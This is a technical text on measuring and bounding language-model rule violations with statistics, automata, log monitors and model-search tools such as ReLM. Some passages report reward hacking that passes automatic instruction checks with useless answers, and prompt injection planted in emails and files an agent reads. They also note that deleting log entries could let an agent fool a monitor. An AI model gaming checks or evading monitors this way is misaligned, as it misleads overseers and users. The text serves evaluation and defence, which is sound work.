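If k of n outputs break the specification, the natural estimate of the violation probability is k/n. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used this kind of score to rank driving plans. They recorded runs in a simulator and calculated the share that satisfied each rule. If no outputs break the specification, the estimate is zero, which is almost certainly too low for a model that gives every token a positive probability.

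A confidence limit is more informative. If the violation probability is p and the outputs are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 1,000 outputs contains a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the model's violation probability is 0.30 per cent. A model with a higher violation probability would produce 1,000 clean outputs less than 5 per cent of the time. For a large number of clean outputs n, the limit is close to 3/n, so getting it below one in a million takes about three million clean outputs.

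A limit of 0.30 per cent may not be very reassuring, because at 100,000 replies a day it allows for up to about 300 violations. A model that breaks the rule once in 1,000 replies has a 37 per cent chance of producing no violations in a test of 1,000 replies.

**The Clopper–Pearson interval** extends this calculation to any number of violations. For a two-sided 95 per cent interval, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have probability 0.025:

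Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. The lower limit is the violation rate at which k or more violations would have probability 0.025, or zero if k is zero. Three violations in 1,000 outputs give an interval from 0.06 to 0.87 per cent. In repeated sampling, the interval contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is, but it's often a little wider than necessary. For zero violations in 1,000, the two-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.37 per cent instead of 0.30, because it allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error on that side. The clinic should choose between the one-sided and two-sided versions before it looks at the results.

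The calculation assumes that every output is an independent draw with the same violation probability. A thousand replies to one prompt meet this assumption, but the result covers only that prompt. To learn about ordinary use, the clinic should draw 1,000 prompts at random from its real traffic and take one reply to each. The limit then applies to the average violation rate over that traffic. An average of 0.3 per cent could still mean the model fails every time on three prompts in a thousand, and someone who knows those prompts can make it fail at will.

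Taking 20 replies to each of 50 prompts takes less work, but the replies to one prompt tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, the 20 replies should be identical, so the clinic effectively has only 50 observations. The upper limit for 50 clean outputs is 5.8 per cent, about 20 times the limit for 1,000.

The limit also applies only to the decoding setting used in the test. The clinic needs a new sample whenever the model version, the system prompt or the kind of patient who writes in changes. It also needs a new sample after a repair. If it rewrites its prompt after seeing violations and then tests on the same patients' messages, it will probably overestimate the improvement.

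Testing many rules raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. With 20 rules, the clinic can set the error rate for each at 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent, so that all 20 limits hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 clean outputs, this doubles each limit from 0.30 to 0.60 per cent. If the clinic only needs to know whether a reply breaks any rule, it can test the intersection of the rules once and keep the limit at 0.30 per cent.

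These checks all treat the model as a black box. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can instead use them to compute bounds that don't depend on sampling error.

### Benchmarks of checkable instructions

Researchers use the same kind of check to compare models. The IFEval benchmark made the approach popular in 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), and a short program checks each type. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives examples such as writing between 100 and 150 words, using the word "delicious" at least three times, or answering in JSON. By 2025, models with only two billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on IFEval.

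In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned the 25 types rather than how to follow instructions in general. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types of instruction, which they attached to 300 unpublished user prompts. People checked that each instruction made sense for its prompt. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 per cent.

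Other successors include MulDimIF, which has 1,200 samples at four levels of difficulty, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text. *MM-IFEval-Pro* covers Chinese and English, with checking rules written for each language.

A program can check all of these instructions, but only some describe regular languages. In the table below, a word is a run of characters without spaces, and a number is a run of digits.

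| Instruction | Regular? | States or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use "delicious" at least three times | Yes | 28 |
| Write 100 to 150 words | Yes | 302 |
| Include exactly five numbers | Yes | 12 |
| Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet, with A after Z | Yes | 54 |
| Use at least two different words | No | The checker has to compare whole words of any length |
| Write two statements for every question | No | The difference between the counts has no limit |
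| Answer in JSON | No | Nesting has no limit |
| Write every fifth word in French | Only with a fixed word list | Otherwise there is no definite set of strings |

How hard an instruction is for a writer to follow has little to do with whether it's regular. The instruction about the alphabet is among the harder ones to follow, but its automaton only has to store the last word's first letter and whether that word has ended. The instruction to use two different words is trivial to follow, but it isn't regular, because its complement contains every reply that repeats one word, and recognising those is the copying problem again.

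IFBench has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the reply with the first or last line removed and with certain formatting marks removed, so a reply that opens with "Sure, here it is" can still pass. If the strict check is regular, the loose one is too, because deleting a line or a fixed set of marks preserves regularity. A loose check would be wrong for the clinic, because it would pass a reply with "Sure!" on the first line and OK on the second, and a program that reads the first line would find neither OK nor REFER.

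Small differences between scores mean little, because with 300 prompts a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from sampling alone.

An answer can also pass an automatic check while saying almost nothing useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer with exactly five numbers. The model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three language models used as judges rated the quality of this answer 2 out of 10. They gave 9.33 to the model's answer to the same request without the five-number instruction. Among the frontier models in the study, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, rates instruction following by the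 IFBench score alone.

Training on the checker makes this worse. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded five small model configurations only for passing such checks, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, while the average quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The smallest model's replies shrank from 485 tokens to 152. With an extra reward for replies that would have been about as likely from the original model without the instruction, the IFBench score rose less, to 34.6 per cent, and quality held at 4.6. The quality ratings come from a language model, so they are less certain than the pass rates, though one-line replies are easy to recognise.

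### Rules over logs of tool calls

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a function that sends an email or makes a payment. The automaton reads each call in the agent's log as one symbol. The rule "no payment before a confirmation" requires only three symbols: confirm, pay and other.

The rule has at least two readings. In the first, one confirmation allows any number of later payments, as in the rule "send only after approve". In the second, each payment uses up the confirmation, and the next payment needs a new one. Both take three states:

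| Logged call | Symbol | State if one confirmation is enough | State if each payment needs a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_invoice | other | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| user_confirms | confirm | confirmed | confirmed |
| send_payment | pay | confirmed | unconfirmed |
| read_invoice | other | confirmed | unconfirmed |
| send_payment | pay | confirmed | broken |

The log passes under the first reading but fails at the fifth call under the second. A checker can stop the second payment only if it checks each call before the call runs, because a check of the log afterwards can only report a payment that has already been made.

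How a policy is interpreted can greatly change the measured violation rate. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. In the airline part, 66.3 per cent of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls, such as changing a booking, broke the policy. The same agent's rate was 36.8 per cent when the policy was interpreted as letting one confirmation cover a batch of changes.

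Neither automaton checks whether the customer confirmed this particular payment. For a fixed list of accounts, a larger automaton could keep a separate state for each. If payees can have any name, the checker has to store names of unlimited length, and the rule is no longer regular. Some systems therefore use more expressive logics. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require an agent to identify a customer before it opens an order, which is a regular rule about sequence. They also require that the order belong to that customer, which the checker has to look up in the shop's records. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with such rules 77.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 per cent.

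#### Replaying rules over recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked existing logs against five general rules, without running any agent. Each rule requires approval before a risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out. Keywords in a tool's name determine its symbol. In one log, the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete become just approval followed by deletion, which satisfies the rule.

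Most of the logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and files that an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs (36 of 123). For the harmless runs, Kekatos and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of 22.0 to 37.8 per cent using Wilson's method. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually slightly wider, is about 21 to 38 per cent. The attacked runs reuse the same tasks with different planted instructions, so they aren't independent, and an interval calculated by either method for the 70.1 per cent would probably be too narrow.

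The false alarms come mainly from how the logs were collected. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains a user approval. On these logs, a rule that requires approval before an action forbids the action entirely. In the banking tasks, which often involve making payments, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

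Approvals appear in logs whose format allows them. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 logs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench's policies tell the agent to ask before it changes anything, and in 52.5 per cent of the logs the user gave explicit permission before a change. No approval tool was available, so a checker that read only the names of tool calls would have missed all of these approvals.

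Early detection was of limited help. In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, a rule was broken before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, the first warning came at the harmful call, which is early enough only if the checker can block that call.

A rule about payees made better use of the log by flagging a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every payment, this lowered false alarms in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent, but also lowered detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The false-alarm figures are based on only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell when Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 runs from many models.

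#### Labels and missing entries

Errors in labelling look just like errors by the agent. Kekatos and colleagues found that their pattern for approvals included "ack", which also occurs in the names of unrelated Slack tools, so harmless calls counted as approvals. They had also labelled some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent. The keywords exactly matched the labels that people assigned by hand for 47 of 54 tools. Under four different labellings, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent.

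The choice of monitoring program mattered much less. On a second collection of 483 recorded attacks, four monitoring programs flagged the same 347. If a checker of this kind produces a surprising result, the labels are the first thing to inspect.

A log can also lack the facts needed to check a rule. *PrefixGuard* (2026) checked 359 runs of a retail agent and compiled two automata for each of its five rules. One detects violations, and the other checks that the log contains the necessary evidence whenever the rule applies. If the first finds no violation but the second finds a gap, the verdict is "unknown" instead of "satisfied". Without the second automaton, deleting entries from a log could improve an agent's score.

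If an agent pays through a general-purpose tool, for example by running a command that contacts the bank, no payment appears in the log unless someone has labelled such commands as payments. The guarantee for exact monitors doesn't cover logs that omit payments in this way.

#### Testing rules on old logs

Testing rules on old logs can also reveal faulty ones before anyone enforces them. NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then tests the rules without a language model. It turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a draft rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that authenticate users, so an agent under this rule could never use any tool.

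Some faults in rules appear only in use. Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recordings of an unguarded agent and counted how often each rule would have refused calls in runs where the agent completed its task. In a development test, one rule would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls to its tool in such runs. A high refusal rate shows which rules to read again, but it doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, because an agent can complete a task by breaking the policy.

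In measurements by the company that built NOMOS, violations on the airline tasks fell from 66.3 per cent of state-changing calls (234 of 353) to 2.6 per cent (3 of 116) with the surviving rules in force. On the retail tasks, they fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 of 116 runs from about 0.5 to 7.4 per cent, which is too narrow because calls in the same conversation aren't independent.

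#### Order and correct answers

Checking logs can find faults even when the final answer is correct. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models 360 runs each on artificial tasks that required a fixed procedure, and checked six kinds of rule. Every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94.4 per cent of runs but passed only 15.3 per cent of the ordering checks. Qwen3-Next-80B passed the most ordering checks, 68.6 per cent, but reached the right answer in only 43.3 per cent of runs. The tools did simple arithmetic, so these rates may not hold for real work.

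Logs cover only the paths an agent has taken. If developers have written an agent as an explicit graph of steps, software can check every path through it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) combines such a graph with the automaton for a rule, as one would intersect two automata, and searches for a reachable violation. If the program finds one, it returns the steps that lead to it. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. In a collection of 18 workflows, 55 per cent lacked a human approval step that the policy required, but Xavier and colleagues built the collection themselves to test the tool, so the figure doesn't show how common the fault is in practice.

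## Searching a model for matching outputs and testing whether it tracks a rule

Testing collected replies is a slow way to find rare faults. If the clinic's assistant prints a patient number once in 100,000 replies, the clinic needs 100,000 replies on average to see one. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can instead search for the most likely replies that contain a patient number. Kuchnik and colleagues built ReLM for this kind of search. It takes a regular expression as a query and returns matching strings that the model can produce.

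### What a ReLM query contains

A query has four parts:

- a regular expression,
- a language model,
- a decoding rule, such as top-k sampling with k = 40, and
- a search order, usually either likeliest first or random.

ReLM compiles the expression into a token automaton and follows only the paths that the decoding rule permits. The result is the intersection of the set of strings that match the expression and the set of strings that the model can produce under the rule. The tester can also mark the start of the expression as a prompt, which is exempt from the decoding rule. For example, the prompt might be "My phone number is", and the rest of the expression might match a ten-digit number.

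Kuchnik and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking when George Washington was born. In a multiple-choice test with four dates, a model may get the answer right just by recognising the year. If the model can write anything, it produces completions such as "this day in 1732" and "a farm", which someone then has to grade. A ReLM query can cover all 13.2 million strings made of a month, a one- or two-digit day and a four-digit year. GPT-2 XL ranked July 4, 1732 first among them and the correct date, February 22, 1732, in the top ten.

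The decoding rule matters because, under plain sampling, the intersection would contain nearly every string that matches the expression. Under top-k, a string is in the intersection only if each of its tokens is among the k most likely at that step. Top-k also makes the search much faster, because it leaves at most k of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at each step, and excluding a token also excludes every string that continues from there.

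A match under top-k may still be extremely unlikely. The 40th most likely token has a probability of at most 1/40, so a string of ten such tokens has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶. The tester therefore needs to know how probable the string is as well as that it matched.

### Searching for the likeliest matches

ReLM uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the most likely matches first. It gives each token's edge in the automaton a length of −log p, where p is the token's probability at that step. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path through the automaton is the most likely token sequence.

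Suppose a pattern allows only the token sequences AX and BY. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. After A, it gives X 0.3, and after B, it gives Y 0.9. The search keeps a list of unfinished sequences and always extends the likeliest:

1. The list starts with A (0.6) and B (0.4).
2. The program extends A and adds AX (0.18).
3. It extends B, which is now the likeliest, and adds BY (0.36).
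4. BY is now the likeliest and is complete, so the program returns it.

Greedy decoding within the pattern would have chosen A and ended with AX, which is half as likely. Dijkstra's algorithm avoids this mistake because adding a token can never make a sequence more likely, so no sequence left on the list can lead to a more likely match than the one it returns. If the search continues, it returns the remaining matches in order of decreasing probability.

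The search ranks token sequences rather than texts, so a text whose probability is divided among many encodings can appear too far down the list. The tester also has to decide whether a match must include the end token. A search for complete replies needs it. Without it, the search ranks prefixes by their probability, which suits a search for a forbidden pattern.

A prompt can also be a pattern that covers many strings. If none of these prompts carried a penalty, the search would have to visit every one before it returned its first result. ReLM instead starts with the prompts to which the model assigns the highest probability, and returns its first results within tens of seconds.

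### Sampling evenly from a pattern

Searching for the most likely strings first returns an unrepresentative set, so it is unsuitable for estimating how often something happens. For these estimates, ReLM samples strings at random. It picks a prompt uniformly from all prompts that match the pattern, then samples the rest of the string according to the model's probabilities.

Choosing uniformly among the edges at each state doesn't give a uniform choice among strings. For the language {a, b, bb, bbb}, a program that picks the first letter with equal probability returns a with probability 1/2, although a is only one of four strings. The program samples strings uniformly if it takes each edge from q to r with probability N(r)/N(q) and stops in an accepting state q with probability 1/N(q), where N(q) is the number of strings that lead from state q to an accepting state. In this example, it picks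 a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. After b it stops with probability 1/3, and after bb with probability 1/2, so each string has a probability of 1/4.

ReLM computes the counts from powers of the automaton's transition matrix. If the automaton has loops, the number of strings may be infinite, so ReLM unrolls the loops up to the model's maximum length. Using the counts made a large difference when Kuchnik and colleagues allowed one edit in a prompt. Without them, 80 per cent of the edits fell in the first six characters instead of being spread evenly over about 20. But if the automaton includes every encoding of each text, ReLM samples uniformly over token sequences, so texts with many encodings still come up too often.

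### The GPT-2 experiments

**Web addresses.** A model that prints working web addresses has probably memorised some of its training data. Kuchnik and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt `https://www.` and compared ReLM's search, which returns the most likely matches first, with ordinary random sampling. They counted an address if it was new and the website responded normally. For random sampling, they tried length limits from 1 to 64 tokens and drew 10,000 samples.

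ReLM found valid addresses 15 times faster than the best random baseline, which sampled up to 16 tokens. About 27 per cent of ReLM's attempts succeeded. With a limit of 64 tokens, random sampling had a similar success rate, 25 per cent, but each attempt took 48 times as long. With a limit of eight tokens or fewer, over 90 per cent of the random samples were duplicates. A working address is only indirect evidence of memorisation, since a model could also assemble one from common parts.

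**Gender and subject.** ReLM completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten subjects, 5,000 times for each. A χ² test measured how strongly the subject depended on gender:

| Query | p-value |
|---|---|
| Canonical encodings, with the prompt | 10⁻²²⁹ |
| The same, with one edit allowed | 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| All encodings, without a prompt | 10⁻¹⁸ |

With canonical encodings, GPT-2 XL associated medicine, social sciences and art with women, and computer science, information systems and engineering with men. Allowing one edit reversed the associations for art and business. Without a prompt, the model wrote the whole sentence and was ten times more likely to use a particular non-canonical encoding of "trained" than the canonical one. Most of these sentences ended in "art" for both genders.

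All three queries showed a dependence that chance can't explain, but its strength, and partly its direction, varied by query. The canonical query with a prompt is closest to ordinary use, because a tokenizer encodes a user's text canonically. Readers can learn little from a report that GPT-2 XL is or isn't biased unless it includes the query used.

**Insults.** Kuchnik and colleagues searched a file of public training text for six insulting words and found 2,807 matches. They cut sentences off just before the insult, used the beginnings as prompts, and checked whether GPT-2 XL could produce the insult under top-k sampling with k = 40. ReLM tested a little over 150 prompts in the time available. With one edit and all encodings allowed, it found that the model could produce the insult for 91 per cent of them.

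An exact search using only canonical encodings succeeded on 37 per cent of the full set of prompts, which gives the reported factor of 2.5. It succeeded on only 27 per cent of the prompts that the wider search had time to cover, so the factor is about 3.4 when both searches are compared on the same prompts. Some of the extra matches were false positives, such as "She's a witch".

When ReLM extracted whole sentences without a prompt, the wider search found 93 times as many matches as the exact one. This figure is less informative because it counts token sequences, and a few long sentences produced a large share of them, with two sentences accounting for more than 1,800 of the 6,616 matches.

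**Language understanding.** The LAMBADA benchmark asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. Kuchnik and colleagues tested four patterns for the answer on the first 500 passages:

| Pattern for the answer | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 27.0% | 41.6% |
| A word from the passage | 43.0% | 56.6% |
| A word followed by the end token | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| The same, without common words such as "it" | 52.2% | 71.0% |

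For one passage, GPT-2 XL answered "J" when the correct word was "Joran". The first pattern accepts "J" as a complete word, while the second requires a word from the passage, which leads to the right answer. The end token prevents the model from predicting a word that would fit only if the sentence continued.

The model is the same in every row, so GPT-2 XL's gain of 29 points comes entirely from specifying the question better. Some of that specification depends on knowing the benchmark. *Replicating ReLM Results* (Adamson and Song, 2025) reports that the answer appears earlier in the passage in about 80 per cent of LAMBADA examples.

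### The replication, later models and closed interfaces

Adamson and Song repeated three of the four experiments on smaller samples and left out the one on insults. With 1,000 web addresses instead of 10,000, ReLM was about ten times faster than the best baseline, compared with 15 times in the original. They attribute the difference to the smaller sample. They also counted redirected addresses as valid, which the original didn't.

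ReLM's search avoids exact duplicates but returns many near-duplicates, so it may not find different websites 10 or 15 times faster. The first three addresses it returned were Pinterest's home page, the same page with a slash at the end, and a longer Pinterest address.

On LAMBADA, the smaller GPT-2 scored 35, 45, 43 and 48 per cent with the four patterns. Tighter patterns helped again, but the total gain was 13 points instead of 25. With only 100 passages, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to confirm what each step contributes. In the gender experiment, the model again associated medicine with women and computer science with men, and the results again depended on whether it received a prompt.

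All these results are for GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The search method should work on any model that supplies next-token probabilities. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes a related method that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and computes the probability that the model produces a certain kind of text within a set number of tokens.

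The search is harder for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could precede it, and there are too many to enumerate. A tester can fix one chain and search the answers that follow it, but the result applies only to that chain.

Limited access to the model is often a greater obstacle. ReLM has to set the beginning of the text, including the start of the model's own reply, and read the probabilities of the tokens that could follow. If a company's interface returns only finished text, the tester can only collect replies and check them. If it returns probabilities for just the few most likely tokens, the search can't follow a pattern past the point where the next required token isn't among them, so it is most likely to miss rare violations.

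### Whether the model distinguishes the rule's states

ReLM looks for individual outputs. A tester may also want to know whether the model's behaviour depends on the distinctions that the rule makes. Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, define this for rules given as a DFA. A model (ε, δ)-matches a DFA if it meets two conditions:

- After any two beginnings that lead to the same state of the DFA, the model behaves similarly, with a divergence of at most ε.
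- After any two beginnings that lead to different states, the model's probabilities differ by at least δ on the endings that the DFA treats differently.

Their measure for distinguishing valid from invalid endings, the Myhill–Nerode divergence, is a graded version of the yes-or-no Myhill–Nerode test. It measures how differently the model treats endings that are valid after only one of two beginnings.

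Under the rule that bb must never occur, the beginnings a and ba both lead to the state "clear", while ab leads to "one-b". The endings that distinguish the two states are those that start with b and don't contain bb. They are allowed after a but forbidden after ab.

The table compares four toy models and measures divergence simply, as the difference in the total probability of these endings. It leaves out beginnings that already contain bb. In each model, the next letter depends only on the previous one, so each model gives the same probabilities after all beginnings in the same state, and ε is zero. Each model stops with probability 0.2 at every step, except that the constrained model stops with probability 2/7 after a b.

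| Model | Chance of b in "clear" | Chance of b in "one-b" | δ | Outputs containing bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier toy model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 26% |
| The same model, constrained | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| A model that rarely writes b | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005% |
| A model that reacts too weakly | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 36% |

The model that rarely writes b breaks the rule only once in 200,000 outputs, but it doesn't respond to the rule's states. The last model does respond to them, yet it breaks the rule more than a third of the time. A tester therefore has to measure whether a model tracks a rule separately from whether it obeys it. If a model has a low violation rate because it rarely comes close to writing a forbidden string, that rate may rise when a prompt brings it closer. For instance, if the clinic's assistant is tested only on inputs without patient numbers, a lack of violations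 is weak evidence of how it would handle an input that contains one.

Laufer and Kleinberg trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on synthetic languages and tested how well their outputs followed the rules. Synthetic languages suit this test because the researcher knows the correct DFA and can tell which beginnings of strings lead to the same state.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Kleinberg co-wrote, used a forerunner of this criterion to test models that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When two sequences of moves lead to the same position, they have the same legal continuations. One measure in the paper is how often a model treats the continuations of two such sequences alike. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, while one trained on championship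 games scored 0.00.

A common test checks only whether the next token is legal, and Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can pass it without tracking the state. Under the clinic's length rule, for example, the first 280 characters are all legal, so a model that doesn't track length passes the test 280 times before it first fails.

Averages can hide the same fault. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can look close to an automaton overall while missing particular transitions. If a model reaches one state in only one of every 10,000 steps, and its predictions there are off by 5 bits, the error adds just 0.0005 bits to the average. The paper therefore splits the divergence into contributions from each state, transition or symbol. For the clinic, the important state is the one after PT- and five digits, which ordinary replies almost never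 reach.

### Learning an automaton from a model

All these tests start from a known rule. A tester can also work in the opposite direction and extract an automaton from the model, then examine it for faults. The standard algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes such algorithms as a game in which a learner reconstructs a hidden DFA by asking a teacher two kinds of question:

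- A **membership query** asks whether a particular string is in the language.
- An **equivalence query** proposes a whole DFA. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of membership queries is generally not enough on its own to identify a language. A different language could agree on every string the learner has tried.

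L* keeps a table in which each row is the beginning of a string and stands for a state, and each column is an ending that helps tell states apart. To learn the "no bb" language, it starts with the empty string ε as the only row and column. The strings ε, a and b are all in the language, so nothing yet separates them, and L* proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything. The teacher returns bb as a counterexample.

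From this, L* finds that the ending b separates ε from b, because b is allowed and bb isn't. It adds a row and a column for b. It then extends each row by one letter and finds that bb behaves like neither existing row, so it adds that too:

| Beginning | Followed by ε | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | allowed | allowed |
| b | allowed | forbidden |
| bb | forbidden | forbidden |

Extending these rows by another letter gives no new pattern of answers, so L* proposes a three-state DFA, which is correct. Rows with different answers must correspond to different states by the Myhill–Nerode test, so L* never proposes a DFA with more states than the smallest correct one.

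#### Using a language model as the teacher

A membership query is easy to answer for a language model under a truncated decoding rule such as top-k. The program checks whether the rule permits each token of the string and the end token after it. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly, because that would require comparing the DFA with the model on every possible string.

Sampling strings from the model, the obvious substitute, can reveal strings that the DFA wrongly rejects but not strings that it wrongly accepts, because the model can produce every sampled string. For example, a DFA that accepts every string agrees with all the samples.

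Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, solve this by recording more about each sample. For every prefix of a sampled string, they note whether the model could stop there and which symbols it could write next. If the model can't write a certain symbol after a prefix, every string that continues that way is outside its language. These labels can contradict the DFA in two ways beyond ordinary membership:

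- The DFA allows a next symbol that the model can't write. The program finds a path from there to an accepting state of the DFA, which gives a string that the DFA wrongly accepts.
- The DFA forbids a next symbol that the model can write. The program asks the model to continue from that symbol, which gives a string that the DFA wrongly rejects.

Either way, the program has an ordinary counterexample, and L* can use it to add a state.

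Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 11 regular languages whose smallest DFAs have between 2 and 86 states, including brackets nested to a limited depth. They tried to recover each DFA from strings the model generated. This often took less than a second for small languages, and about 100 strings were enough for the bracket languages. The original L* failed to recover the bracket languages it was tried on even with 1,000 strings, about 99.5 per cent of which were valid.

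The most useful results came from models that had learned imperfectly. Parity, the language of all strings with an odd number of 1s, needs a DFA with only two states, but the DFA recovered from an imperfect model was much larger. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the two and searched for strings that only one of them accepts. This revealed errors that a check of sampled strings, like those in the previous section, would have missed, because every string they had sampled from the model was correct.

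#### Why a learned automaton is only approximate

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that their method is probably approximately correct if the model's possible outputs form a regular language. This means that, with any chosen level of confidence, the probability that a string drawn from the model has at least one wrong label along it stays below any chosen limit. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the required accuracy and confidence, and the length of the longest generated string.

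The theorem limits the average error, so a learned DFA can still be wrong about strings that the model rarely produces. This is a serious problem for a tester looking for rare violations. Testing the DFA on extra strings reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) states that, for black-box systems in general, a learner that relies on such tests guarantees agreement only on the inputs it has tried.

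A learned DFA also depends on the decoding setting. Raising k can let the model write new strings, so the tester has to learn the DFA again. Under plain sampling, the model can write almost every string, so a single accepting state describes its output well and there is hardly anything to learn.

Size is the main practical obstacle. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that poorly trained models typically correspond to DFAs with thousands of states, and that their program became slow at around 1,000 states. The work at each stage grows with the product of the numbers of rows, columns and symbols. With 1,000 rows, 100 columns and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that is about five billion entries. Nobody has yet used this method to extract a full automaton for a commercial assistant, and at this scale it seems unlikely to happen soon.

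#### Automata with probabilities

A DFA also discards the model's probabilities, so it treats a string that appears in half of all outputs the same as one that appears once in a billion. Other methods learn an automaton whose transitions have probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) learned such automata from small recurrent networks. On some of its test languages, simple models that predict the next symbol from the last few symbols were strong competitors.

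With probabilities, it's less clear when two beginnings should share a state, because a model rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after both. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) compares beginnings by whether the next-symbol probabilities stay similar after every possible continuation. But similarity doesn't always divide beginnings into separate groups. If the probabilities of the symbol *a* after three beginnings are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, and the tolerance is 0.05, the middle one is similar to both others, but those two aren't similar to each other. Rounding the probabilities first gives separate groups, but it splits up close values that fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

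Extracting an automaton from a language model is easier under a narrow constraint, because the automaton has to describe only what the model does within that constraint. *A formal approach for understanding the behavior of constrained language models* extracts finite-state descriptions in this way from current open-weight models such as Qwen3.

If the clinic had a learned DFA for its assistant, it could intersect that DFA with the pattern for patient numbers. Any string in the intersection would be a candidate violation, and a single membership query would show whether the assistant can write it. An empty intersection would be much weaker evidence, because the learned DFA may be missing the rare replies that contain a patient number.

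## Bounding the probability that a model breaks the specification

A search for the likeliest violations can show that a model breaks a rule, but not how often it does so overall. For that, a tester has to add up the probabilities of all the complete outputs that the specification accepts. If μ(s) is the probability that the model writes the complete output s, the probability of compliance is

P = Σ μ(s), over all complete outputs s that the specification accepts

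and the violation probability is 1 − P. This assumes that every output ends, either because the model stops or because a token cap stops it.

The sum usually has far too many terms to list. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁸³ sequences of 16 tokens. For some simple models, though, solving a few equations gives the sum without listing its terms.

### Models with an exact answer

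Take a toy model that at every step writes a with probability 0.6, writes b with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.1. The rule is again that bb must never occur. Let x be the probability that the finished output complies if the automaton is now in the state "clear", and y the same probability from "one-b":

x = 0.1 + 0.6x + 0.3y

y = 0.1 + 0.6x

In "one-b", another b breaks the rule, so that case adds nothing to y. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.22x = 0.13, so x = 13/22, or about 0.591, and the model breaks the rule in about 41 per cent of its outputs. The earlier toy model wrote b just as often but broke the rule in 26 per cent of its outputs, because it was twice as likely to stop at each step.

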